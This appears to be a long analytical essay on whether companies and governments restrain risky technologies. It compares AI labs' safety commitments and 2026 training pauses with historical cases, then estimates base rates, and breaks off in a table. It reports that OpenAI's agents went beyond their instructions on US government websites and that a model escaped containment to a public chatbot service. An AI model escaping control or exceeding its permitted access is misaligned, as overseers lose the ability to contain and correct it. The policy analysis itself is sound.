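OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated the risk a model still posed after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. Only models rated high or below could be "developed further". In April 2025 OpenAI replaced that limit with a requirement that safeguards during development "sufficiently minimize" the risks. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

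The 2025 version also said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore both allowed themselves to relax their commitments in response to careless competitors before either faced a decision about a Critical model.

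OpenAI faced that decision in August 2026, when it suspected that Astra was Critical. It slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had acted more than three weeks before it was sure, which is what a cautious policy should produce. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework, so the rule that worked may change.

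In June 2018, shortly after deciding not to renew its contract for Project Maven, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

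Google removed the list in February 2025. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but do not rule out weapons. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited the global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They did not say that AI weapons had proved safer than Google thought in 2018. People who believe democracies need such weapons may think the change was wise, but Google ended its promise because of what other countries were doing.

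### Scores for the voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

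The average score was a little over half. OpenAI did best, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that a company had published no evidence, so a firm with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with none. Because the study measures how much the public can verify, the companies' actual conduct may be better than their scores.

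At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. Four more companies joined later. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with safety frameworks, 60% of the 20 that signed.

The nonprofit SaferAI graded those 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. The standard was demanding, since few young industries would do well against criteria designed for mature ones. But one of the most common gaps was not specifying the capabilities at which development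 would pause, which was close to the main thing the companies had promised in Seoul.

### The pause nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

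No major developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticized the letter and did not present this as a response to it. Not having started the next model does not by itself count as restraint. The letter also asked for a publicly verifiable pause covering all the main developers, which nobody had the means to arrange quickly.

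### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. For two weeks, the company halted *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI said on August 18 that it paused because of the break-in and the early signs that Astra might be Critical. It used the time to strengthen and test its research systems and to extend its monitoring.

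OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was partial. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Other work stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, including OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra.

The second pause was broader. After the September 20 escape, in which a model reached a public chatbot service, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The public learned of this about five days later, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that OpenAI promised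 to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on October 1, after adding safeguards, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. (KSL dates the escape to September 2, probably a misprint for September 20.) Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had set its own condition for restarting and decided for itself that the condition was met. The evaluators' findings suggest that its confidence was a weak test.

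These pauses partly support Yann LeCun's claim that people won't build AI they realize is unsafe. OpenAI went further than Ethyl did after 1926. It stopped valuable work without a court order or a law requiring it to, and it has described the halt as harmful to its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

But OpenAI stopped only after its models had escaped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that there had been warning signs weeks before the July break-in. Both times OpenAI stopped to repair its safeguards and then carried on building. The airline that grounded its Comet jets in 1954 also made changes and resumed flying them, with fatal results. Counting the second pause from September 20, OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, about a seventh of what the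 2023 letter had asked for, and they bound only one company.

### What governments did

The companies that signed the White House commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, but federal regulation did not follow. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2026 Trump agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. Members of Congress have proposed measures such as an AI Kill Switch Act, publicized by the Office of Rep. Lieu, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law to slow advanced AI development.

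States did more. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026, and New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code for AI developers. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes some voluntary promises legally binding. But each company writes its own framework, and the state cannot punish it for weakening that framework if it publishes its reasons.

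The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, as planned, and its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for a delay.

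### Updating or erosion

A fixed policy would be poorly suited to a technology that changes every few months. *Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), supports this with a mathematical model, in which a firm learns whether a technology is dangerous partly by expanding it, which may be irreversible, and partly by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the technology can advance in each period, revised as evidence arrives.

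Under the model, a limit should be revised when people learn more about the technology. That includes learning, as Anthropic did, that its thresholds were ambiguous, but in the model bad news would lower the limit and uncertainty would not simply remove it. The model has only one firm, so it cannot be used to judge whether a company should relax its rules because of a rival. It also assumes that someone other than the firm sets the limit.

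The argument for relaxing a rule because of competition is that a careful company can do more good at the front of the field than behind it. If Anthropic stopped and a careless rival did not, the world might get the same dangerous AI a few months later from people who care less about safety. This argument is reasonable, but every company can make it about its rivals, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. American CFC producers similarly objected, with some justification, that acting alone would hand their market to foreign companies, and a treaty solved that problem.

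The timing of a revision is one way to tell the two readings apart. A company that is learning should change its rules when it gets new evidence, while one under pressure will tend to change them just before they become hard to follow. Anthropic's record is mixed. It released Version 3 before reaching the levels that would have required the hardest safeguards, and it announced the change openly. But an earlier revision, which took effect on May 14, 2025, about a week before Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards, narrowed the range of company insiders those safeguards had to stop.

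If a company revises its promises honestly, some revisions should make them stricter at the company's expense. Anthropic's 2026 policy added duties to report risks, including those of some models it uses only internally, but removed a duty to stop. OpenAI tightened its rules considerably in 2026, but it did so after an embarrassing failure, so the changes are better evidence of how it responds to accidents than of how it responds to competition.

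The most informative test would come if companies could no longer blame their rivals for weakening their promises. OpenAI has said it will seek international agreement on when AI development should "slow or stop". If the leading developers accepted common limits that outsiders could check, Anthropic's policy would commit it to matching their safeguards or delaying its most capable models. A company that had weakened its promise only because of its rivals should welcome such limits and support laws that bind everyone. Williams and Freund already think Anthropic does less to promote regulation than its argument implies it should. If companies found new objections once their rivals were bound, that would be strong evidence of erosion.

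For now, Google's change is better explained by competition eroding its promise than by new knowledge, since its published reasons concerned competition between countries and not anything it had learned about weapons. Both explanations apply to Anthropic's revision. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were hard to apply, which was a reason to rewrite them, but only competition explains why it stopped promising to pause.

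### Scorecard

The company policies and voluntary commitments have no lag because they were not responses to a particular harm. OpenAI's promises of September 2026 have the same lag as its earlier promises about containment.

Google's pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause are rated "wrong" because each was an open-ended rule that the company withdrew, not because either company broke its rule while it was in force. Anthropic says it never reached the point of having to pause, so a more lenient judge would call its promise "still open", but no future event can now test that promise. Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 is rated "partly right" because the company described some of the abilities but not the safeguards.

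OpenAI's promise about Critical models is left out here because it was scored with the company's other containment rules. The 2023 letter is not scored because it was a request. Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's version 3, as writing that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", but that statement is too vague to score.

| Who and when | Prediction | Stated confidence | Test | Lag | Verdict |
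|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | It will not pursue AI for weapons | Not stated | Keeping rules in force | None | Wrong |
| Companies that signed the White House commitments, from July 2023 | They will test their models, protect them from theft and keep six other commitments | Not stated | Testing before use | None | Partly right |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It will pause whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | "We commit" | Keeping rules in force | None | Wrong |
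| Anthropic, September 2023 | It will define ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3 | "Commit" | Testing before use | None | Partly right |
| Companies that signed the Seoul commitments, from May 2024 | They will publish safety frameworks by February 2025 | Not stated | Testing before use | None | Partly right |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It will delay highly capable models if it is clearly ahead or its rivals have stronger safeguards | "We will delay" | Testing before use | None | Still open |
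| OpenAI, September 2026 | It will resume training only once it is confident that it has additional safeguards | "Only when we are confident" | Stopping on evidence of harm | About 2 years | Right |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | It will have to pause again as AI develops | "Expects" (Condon's paraphrase) | Stopping on evidence of harm | About 2 years | Still open |

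## Counting the cases

The nine scorecards contain 56 predictions, 36 about earlier technologies and 20 about AI. The table adds up their verdicts.

| Case | Predicted | Right | Right but late | Partly right | Wrong | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Caution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Leaded gasoline | Recklessness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recombinant DNA | Caution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
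| Recombinant DNA | Recklessness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CFCs | Caution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Social media | Caution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Social media | Recklessness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain-of-function research and mirror life | Caution | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nuclear and biological weapons, cloning and embryo editing | Caution | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Nuclear and biological weapons, cloning and embryo editing | Recklessness | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
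| **All historical cases** | **Caution** | **6** | **3** | **7** | **6** | **4** |
| **All historical cases** | **Recklessness** | **3** | **0** | **3** | **4** | **0** |
| AI: containment and testing | Caution | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| AI: containment and testing | Recklessness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI: slow adoption | Caution | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AI: promises to slow or stop | Caution | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

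The historical count excludes the AI predictions because nine of the 20 are still unresolved, and because using past technologies to forecast AI would be circular if the sample already included AI.

Among the historical predictions, 22 predictions of caution and all ten predictions of recklessness have an outcome. Six of the 22 predictions of caution were right (27%), as were three of the ten predictions of recklessness (30%). The two groups were therefore about equally accurate, and neither did well. Counting late and partial successes raises the totals to 16 of the 22 predictions of caution and six of the ten predictions of recklessness.

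### Three outcomes for nine technologies

To estimate how often institutions were careful, it is better to count each technology once and record what happened to it. Counting predictions instead measures how well people forecast, and it gives the most weight to the technologies that attracted the most forecasts.

*Caution before wide use* means that people tested or limited the technology because of its risks before its use became common. A brief suspension alone does not count. *Action within five years* is based on the lags in the scorecards. *Restraint lasting ten years* counts from the first effective restriction, however late that came, and a few violations do not end it. Mirror life is missing because nobody can make it yet.

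| Technology | Caution before wide use | Action within five years of credible evidence | Restraint lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | No (disputed) | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | Yes (disputed) |
| CFCs | No | Yes (disputed) | Yes |
| Social media | No | No (disputed) | Too early to tell |
| Gain-of-function research | Yes | Yes | No (disputed) |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes (disputed) | No (disputed) | Yes |
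| Biological weapons | Yes (disputed) | No (disputed) | No (disputed) |
| Human cloning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embryo editing | Yes | Yes | Yes (disputed) |
| **Total** | **6 of 9** | **5 of 9** | **6 of 8** |

A reasonable judge could reverse 11 of the 26 answers. Leaded gasoline did get a seven-month study before most drivers used it. The United States dropped two atomic bombs within weeks of its first test, which suggests little caution, but few countries ever acquired the weapons. American regulators acted on CFC aerosols within about three years but did not act on other uses for more than a decade. Australia restricted children's social media accounts about four years after the evidence came out, while other countries did less.

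Whether a case counts as lasting restraint depends on how much weakening or cheating a judge will tolerate. The NIH relaxed its DNA rules within five years but kept many safeguards. Some federal restriction on gain-of-function research has existed since 2014, though for years it applied to almost no projects. Nearly all scientists kept to the rule on embryo editing, but one broke it. The Soviet Union secretly built more biological weapons while the United States gave them up.

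### Laplace's rule

The obvious estimate of a base rate is the number of successes divided by the number of cases. With few cases this can give absurd answers. Three successes in three cases would mean that success is certain. *Laplace's rule*, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimate is

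(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that, before anyone looked at a case, every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. For 2 successes in 7 cases, it gives 3/9, or 33%. Under the same assumption, the true rate after *s* successes in *n* cases has a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *n* − *s* + 1. For 2 in 7, this gives a 95% probability that the true rate is between about 9% and 65%.

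For the three outcomes, the arithmetic is:

- Caution before wide use: (6 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 7/11, or 64%
- Action within five years: (5 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 6/11, or 55%
- Restraint lasting ten years: (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 7/10, or 70%

The last two columns of the next table show the estimates with every disputed answer counted as "no" and then with every one counted as "yes".

| Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval | All disputed answers "no" | All disputed answers "yes" |
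|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution before wide use | 64% | 35% to 88% | 45% | 73% |
| Action within five years | 55% | 26% to 81% | 45% | 82% |
| Restraint lasting ten years | 70% | 40% to 93% | 50% | 90% |

These figures are too uncertain to show whether institutions usually act in time. The estimate is 55%, with an interval from 26% to 81%, so the true rate could be a third or three quarters. The high figure for lasting restraint is also less reassuring than it looks, because it counts leaded gasoline as a success on the grounds that the restrictions lasted, even though they came half a century late.

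The rule gives 7/24, or 29%, for predictions of caution (with an interval from 13% to 48%) and 4/12, or 33%, for predictions of recklessness (11% to 61%). The disputed verdicts make little difference. The figure for caution would rise to 30% if Kehoe's pledge were "still open" instead of "wrong", and would not change if DuPont's were "wrong" instead of "right but late".

The choice of what counts as a success matters much more. Counting late predictions as right raises the success rate for predictions of caution from 29% to 42% (10/24), and counting partly right ones as well raises it to 71% (17/24). Someone could honestly report either 29% or 71% from the same verdicts.

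### The price of confidence

The *Brier rule*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalizes a confident wrong forecast more than a hesitant one, while a verdict of "wrong" treats them alike. The score is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 95% chance scores (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, if it happens and 0.95², or about 0.90, if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

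The penalty for misplaced confidence is therefore large. A forecaster who always says 95% has to be right more than 72% of the time to beat one who always says 50%.

None of the historical predictions included a percentage, so nobody can compute their true scores. But seven of them used words close to certainty. Kehoe, Cumming, Snow, the Soviet government, and Zavos and Antinori were wrong, while Sinsheimer and Mike Harris of ICI were right. If we read all seven as 95% predictions, their average score is 0.65. If we read them as only 70%, it is 0.38, which is still worse than the score for guessing 50% every time. Seven is a tiny sample, and somebody else might pick different phrases as the confident ones, but firm language gave listeners little reason for extra trust.

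### Why the count is fragile

The 95% intervals account for chance variation in a small sample. They assume that the cases are independent and form a random sample of all past technologies, but neither assumption is true.

Cases of recklessness are easier to find than cases of caution. A company that drops a chemical after an animal test shows harm leaves an internal report, while a company that sells it for 50 years leaves lawsuits and books. Suppose that institutions handled 60 of 100 technologies cautiously and the other 40 recklessly. If historians write about half of the reckless cases but only a tenth of the cautious ones, readers will find 20 stories of recklessness and 6 of caution. They would estimate that institutions were cautious in 23% of cases instead of 60%.

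The table is also biased in the other direction. It includes the nuclear and cloning cases because people predicted recklessness and most of what they feared did not happen. Those cases supply six of the ten predictions of recklessness, including all four that were wrong. Excluding them leaves four predictions, three of which were right, and doubles the pessimists' apparent accuracy under Laplace's rule from 33% to 67%.

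The cases also influenced one another. David Baltimore helped organize Asilomar and, 40 years later, led the summit on gene editing. General Motors' laboratories produced both leaded gasoline and CFCs. Biologists remembered Asilomar and were proud of it, so their later caution partly repeats that case. If recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research, cloning and embryo editing are counted as one case, the count for caution before wide use falls to 3 of 6, an estimate of 50%. The count for action within five years falls to 2 of 6, an estimate of 38% with an interval from 10% to 71%.

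Scholars who study different questions about the same history create a similar illusion of agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, cites five studies on the early years of nuclear technology alone. Even if all five are good, they describe only one case.

The overall figure of 64% is also misleading because it pools technologies with very different records. Caution came before wide use in all four kinds of laboratory research in the table, but in none of the three commercial products (leaded gasoline, CFCs and social media). Laplace's rule gives 83% for the research and 20% for the products.

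One reason to doubt this split is that it is easy to find a dividing line after seeing the results. But *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares a different set of issues, reports a similar pattern. It finds that societies have managed risks from scientific research better than risks from technology already in use. Risks were also easier to manage when people understood how the harm came about, or when precautions were built into equipment and bureaucratic routine. The harder ones included risks that depended on how people responded to an innovation and risks from broad, loosely defined capabilities.

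### How other collections chose their cases

Other researchers have gathered cases of this kind, and their conclusions depend heavily on where they looked. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) took its 14 case studies from "well-known hazards" about which enough was known to judge the response. That is a sensible way to find lessons, but a suspected danger would rarely become a well-known hazard if it turned out to be harmless or if somebody removed it before it did much damage.

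The agency asked experts to write the chapters, and most had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole. Michael Gilbertson, who wrote about pollution in the Great Lakes, had spent years campaigning to clean them up. They knew their subjects very well, but someone whose warning was ignored may not be the best judge of whether the delay was reasonable. The editors disclosed this involvement. They also searched for false alarms, without success. People in industry recommended a publication with about 25 examples, but were unwilling to put forward even the strongest half dozen.

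Alongside its cases of inaction, the 2001 volume lists four early American restrictions, including a ban in the early 1970s on feeding people or animals the meat of sheep and goats with scrapie, a disease related to BSE. The ban may have helped the United States avoid BSE. The same case can therefore be a failure in Britain and a success in America, so giving each hazard a single verdict requires choosing which country to judge.

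*Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2013) covers topics that its editors chose with an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. They added hazards such as leaded gasoline, DDT and secondhand smoke. Nine of the ten chapters on health hazards concern warnings that people ignored. The volume's harsh view of leaded gasoline doesn't independently confirm the verdicts on Kehoe and Cumming, because it covers the same history.

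The tenth chapter, Hansen and Tickner's review of false alarms, has a sample with the opposite bias. They searched for claims of needless regulation, and most of the 88 cases came from a few writers, several of them critics of regulation. Their full list breaks down as follows.

| How Hansen and Tickner classified the alleged false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
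| The risk was real | 28 |
| Governments never regulated it | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 |
| A genuine false alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner could settle 32 cases as either real risks or false alarms, and only four of these (12.5%) were false alarms. But if half of the unsettled cases also turned out to be false alarms, the share would rise to 20 of 64, or 31%. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, they left BSE among the unsettled cases more than a decade after the British inquiry had counted its human victims. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

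Their definition also excludes any alarm that governments ignored, such as the claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. This was good judgment, but neither a count of false alarms nor a count of missed warnings would include it as a success. Hansen and Tickner show that critics exaggerate the number of needless rules. But their study can't supply a base rate for caution, because it sorts cases mainly by whether the danger was real rather than by whether anyone acted in time.

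Writers who favor light regulation also have their preferred examples. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) argues for flexible rules and industry involvement, citing the recombinant DNA moratorium and the 1944 convention on international air travel, both usually considered successes. But leaded gasoline, which caused widespread harm, also had flexible rules and a great deal of industry involvement.

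### MIRI's six criteria and the 2008 financial crisis

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tried in 2013 to choose cases by their features instead of their outcomes. It asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policymakers had handled events resembling the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that would make a past case relevant:

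1. The threat could become serious at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult coordination between countries.
4. Preparing for it may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

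Few other collections state their criteria this clearly, and a critic can check each case against them. Sinick set climate change aside because he expected its damage to be much smaller than AI's and to fall mostly on poor people rather than on policymakers. He excluded solar storms, which can damage power grids, because even the highest estimate of their cost, $30 billion a year or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, was far below the about $13 trillion that the 2008 financial crisis had cost Americans. The eradication of smallpox also fit poorly because the disease was thousands of years old.

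Smallpox was the clearest success on the list. Sinick looked only briefly at CFCs, which MIRI thought might be another success. That left the financial crisis, a failure, with the most influence on the findings. Nothing suggests that he wanted this result, and MIRI promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange behind the study. It also warned that so few cases could not support confident conclusions. But the study shows that good criteria do not remove selection effects if a researcher has time to examine only one or two cases properly.

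Sinick based his account of the crisis on a book by the economist Alan Blinder. Banks had lent heavily to people who were unlikely to repay, then packaged the loans into securities and sold them. Sinick saw two causes that might recur with AI. Powerful people were overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, and some risks were no agency's responsibility, so each agency could leave them to others. He called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will deal with AI successfully. The modest wording seems right because the crisis fits the six criteria only loosely. The world had plenty of experience with financial crises, and many of the people involved were paid well for taking the risks.

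The crisis is better evidence about self-regulation, because a leading believer in it admitted a mistake. Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for 18 years. In 1994 he told Congress that nothing about federal regulation made it superior to regulation by the market. *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2010) records his testimony of October 23, 2008. Greenspan said he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their own shareholders, and that he was in "a state of shocked disbelief". Lenders had been able to sell their loans so quickly that they had little reason to check whether borrowers could repay.

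Greenspan said he had been only "partially" wrong, and that most *derivatives*, contracts whose value depends on some other asset or rate, were still working well. Other people at the hearing blamed gaps between regulators, or the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But Greenspan's admission is unusually valuable because he had strong reasons not to make it. Christopher Cox, who had co-sponsored the amendment that became Section 230 and now chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, went further at the same hearing, saying that "voluntary regulation of financial conglomerates does not work".

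Greenspan also described a selection effect. He said the banks' risk models generally used data from only the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria". Even if the models processed this data correctly, it left out periods of stress. Including them would have required the banks to hold much more capital.

Including the financial crisis in the historical count would probably add two failures. Nobody had limited the new securities before they were widely used, and a Federal Reserve governor had raised the problem of predatory lending with Greenspan around 2000, several years before the crash. The estimate for caution before wide use would fall from 64% to 58%, and the estimate for action within five years would fall from 55% to 50%. But the crisis comes to mind because it was a famous failure, so including it would make the sample more biased.

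### A better way to sample

The simplest improvement is to have someone else choose the cases before the outcomes are known. The sociologist Allan Mazur did something close to this. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, a generation after they occurred, using cases that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified. This meant Mazur couldn't drop cases that spoiled his argument. But Lawless had listed only controversies, so he would have left out any technology that people made safe without public fuss.

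A better study would start from technologies instead of alarms. Researchers could list every new technology described in trade directories, patent records and science magazines from a few fixed years, such as 1950, 1960, 1970 and 1980, and then draw a random sample. Patent records would include some inventions that companies abandoned before selling them. A cutoff of 1980 would leave more than 40 years for slow harms to appear.

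One team would then search the same newspapers, company reports and legislative hearings for predictions about each technology, without reading about what happened later. A second team, which had not seen the predictions, would date the first credible evidence of harm and the first effective action. At least two people would reach each verdict independently and publish their disagreements. Technologies with a shared history, such as the four kinds of biological research, would count as one group.

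Judges should also give ranges, because the single verdicts in most collections hide a lot of uncertainty. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) gave ranges when it looked for people who had tackled a severe problem decades early. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of some 20 cases and rated it from 0 to 10 on criteria such as how new the threat was, giving a low estimate, a high estimate and a best guess. The high estimates were on average 80% above the low ones.

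The sample would have to be much larger than nine. If the true rate is near 50%, researchers need about 96 independent cases to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. But a random draw of 96 technologies would consist mostly of things like adhesives and kitchen appliances, with perhaps one or two that could kill millions of people. Researchers could instead include every technology that experts of the time considered extremely dangerous, plus a random one in 20 of the rest. They would then count each ordinary technology 20 times in the overall rate and calculate a separate rate for the dangerous ones. That separate rate would still be based on few cases, because there have been few such technologies.

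## Applying the record to forecasts about AI

In the historical cases, institutions acted within five years of credible evidence about 55% of the time. Forecasters who apply that figure to AI assume that AI resembles an average of leaded gasoline, gene splicing and nuclear weapons. A more careful forecaster would identify which features of a technology were associated with restraint and check how many of them AI has.

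### What restrained technologies had in common

The cases suggest that several features favor restraint: little profit at stake, visible harm, available substitutes, few producers, and compliance that outsiders can check. No single feature was enough. Leaded gasoline, for example, had both substitutes and few producers but was not restrained. Nine technologies are also too few to separate the effects of these features, especially since they tend to occur together. In 1974, for instance, gene splicing earned no profit and few laboratories could do it.

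Another feature is a regulator who gets the blame for approving something harmful but not for blocking something useful. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives evidence of this, drawing on the researcher Jeffrey Heninger's studies of three technologies that people held back despite large benefits. One is geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Another is the human challenge trial, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly.

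| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion | Climate scientists and activists opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Bans, and safety rules that made American plants about ten times as expensive to build |
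| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards |

A table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* roughly estimates that forgoing nuclear power costs only $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and that the lack of challenge trials led to 100,000 to 1 million deaths.

It is also unclear how tempted anyone was to go ahead. A society that builds nuclear plants gets cleaner air, but the company that builds them can't charge for it. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little more from selling their vaccines two months earlier. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and says the temptation could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI developers expect to keep much more of the value they create, so similar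 pressures would probably restrain them less than these cases suggest.

The cases do show that a small group can hold back a technology at an early stage. Geoengineering research was close to taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke with that norm. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. AI is well past that early stage, and many thousands of people have built careers on it.

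### Technologies nobody built

AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas gives a much longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Engineers dropped nuclear-powered aircraft because of their cost and danger.

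Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been, partly because weapons that nobody built get less attention than those that exist. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when in fact someone decided against it. But Maas was looking for cases of restraint, so his list can't provide a base rate, and many of his examples have little to do with caution. English inventors, for example, neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

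He also identifies three conditions that helped governments and companies hold back on their own: development was long, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way; one institution was in control; and the public disliked the technology. He considers all three weaker or absent for AI, where developers, for example, sell each new model while they work on the next.

### How AI rates on each feature

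*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear technology was dangerous, but it was expensive to develop and depended on materials that inspectors could count. Encryption software was cheap to develop and easy to copy, and American export controls failed to stop its spread. AI resembles both, because training an advanced model takes a lot of specialized hardware, but the finished model is a set of files that can be copied.

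Vermeer concludes that AI might suit nuclear-style controls if it turns out to be dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. If it is dangerous but cheap, the rules for genetic engineering would be a better guide. Those rules worked at first because the researchers broadly agreed about the danger, but there is no such agreement among AI researchers.

The table rates AI on each feature as of December 2026.

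| Feature | Does AI have it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Partly | Investigators quickly traced the July break-in to OpenAI's agents, but the damage was limited |
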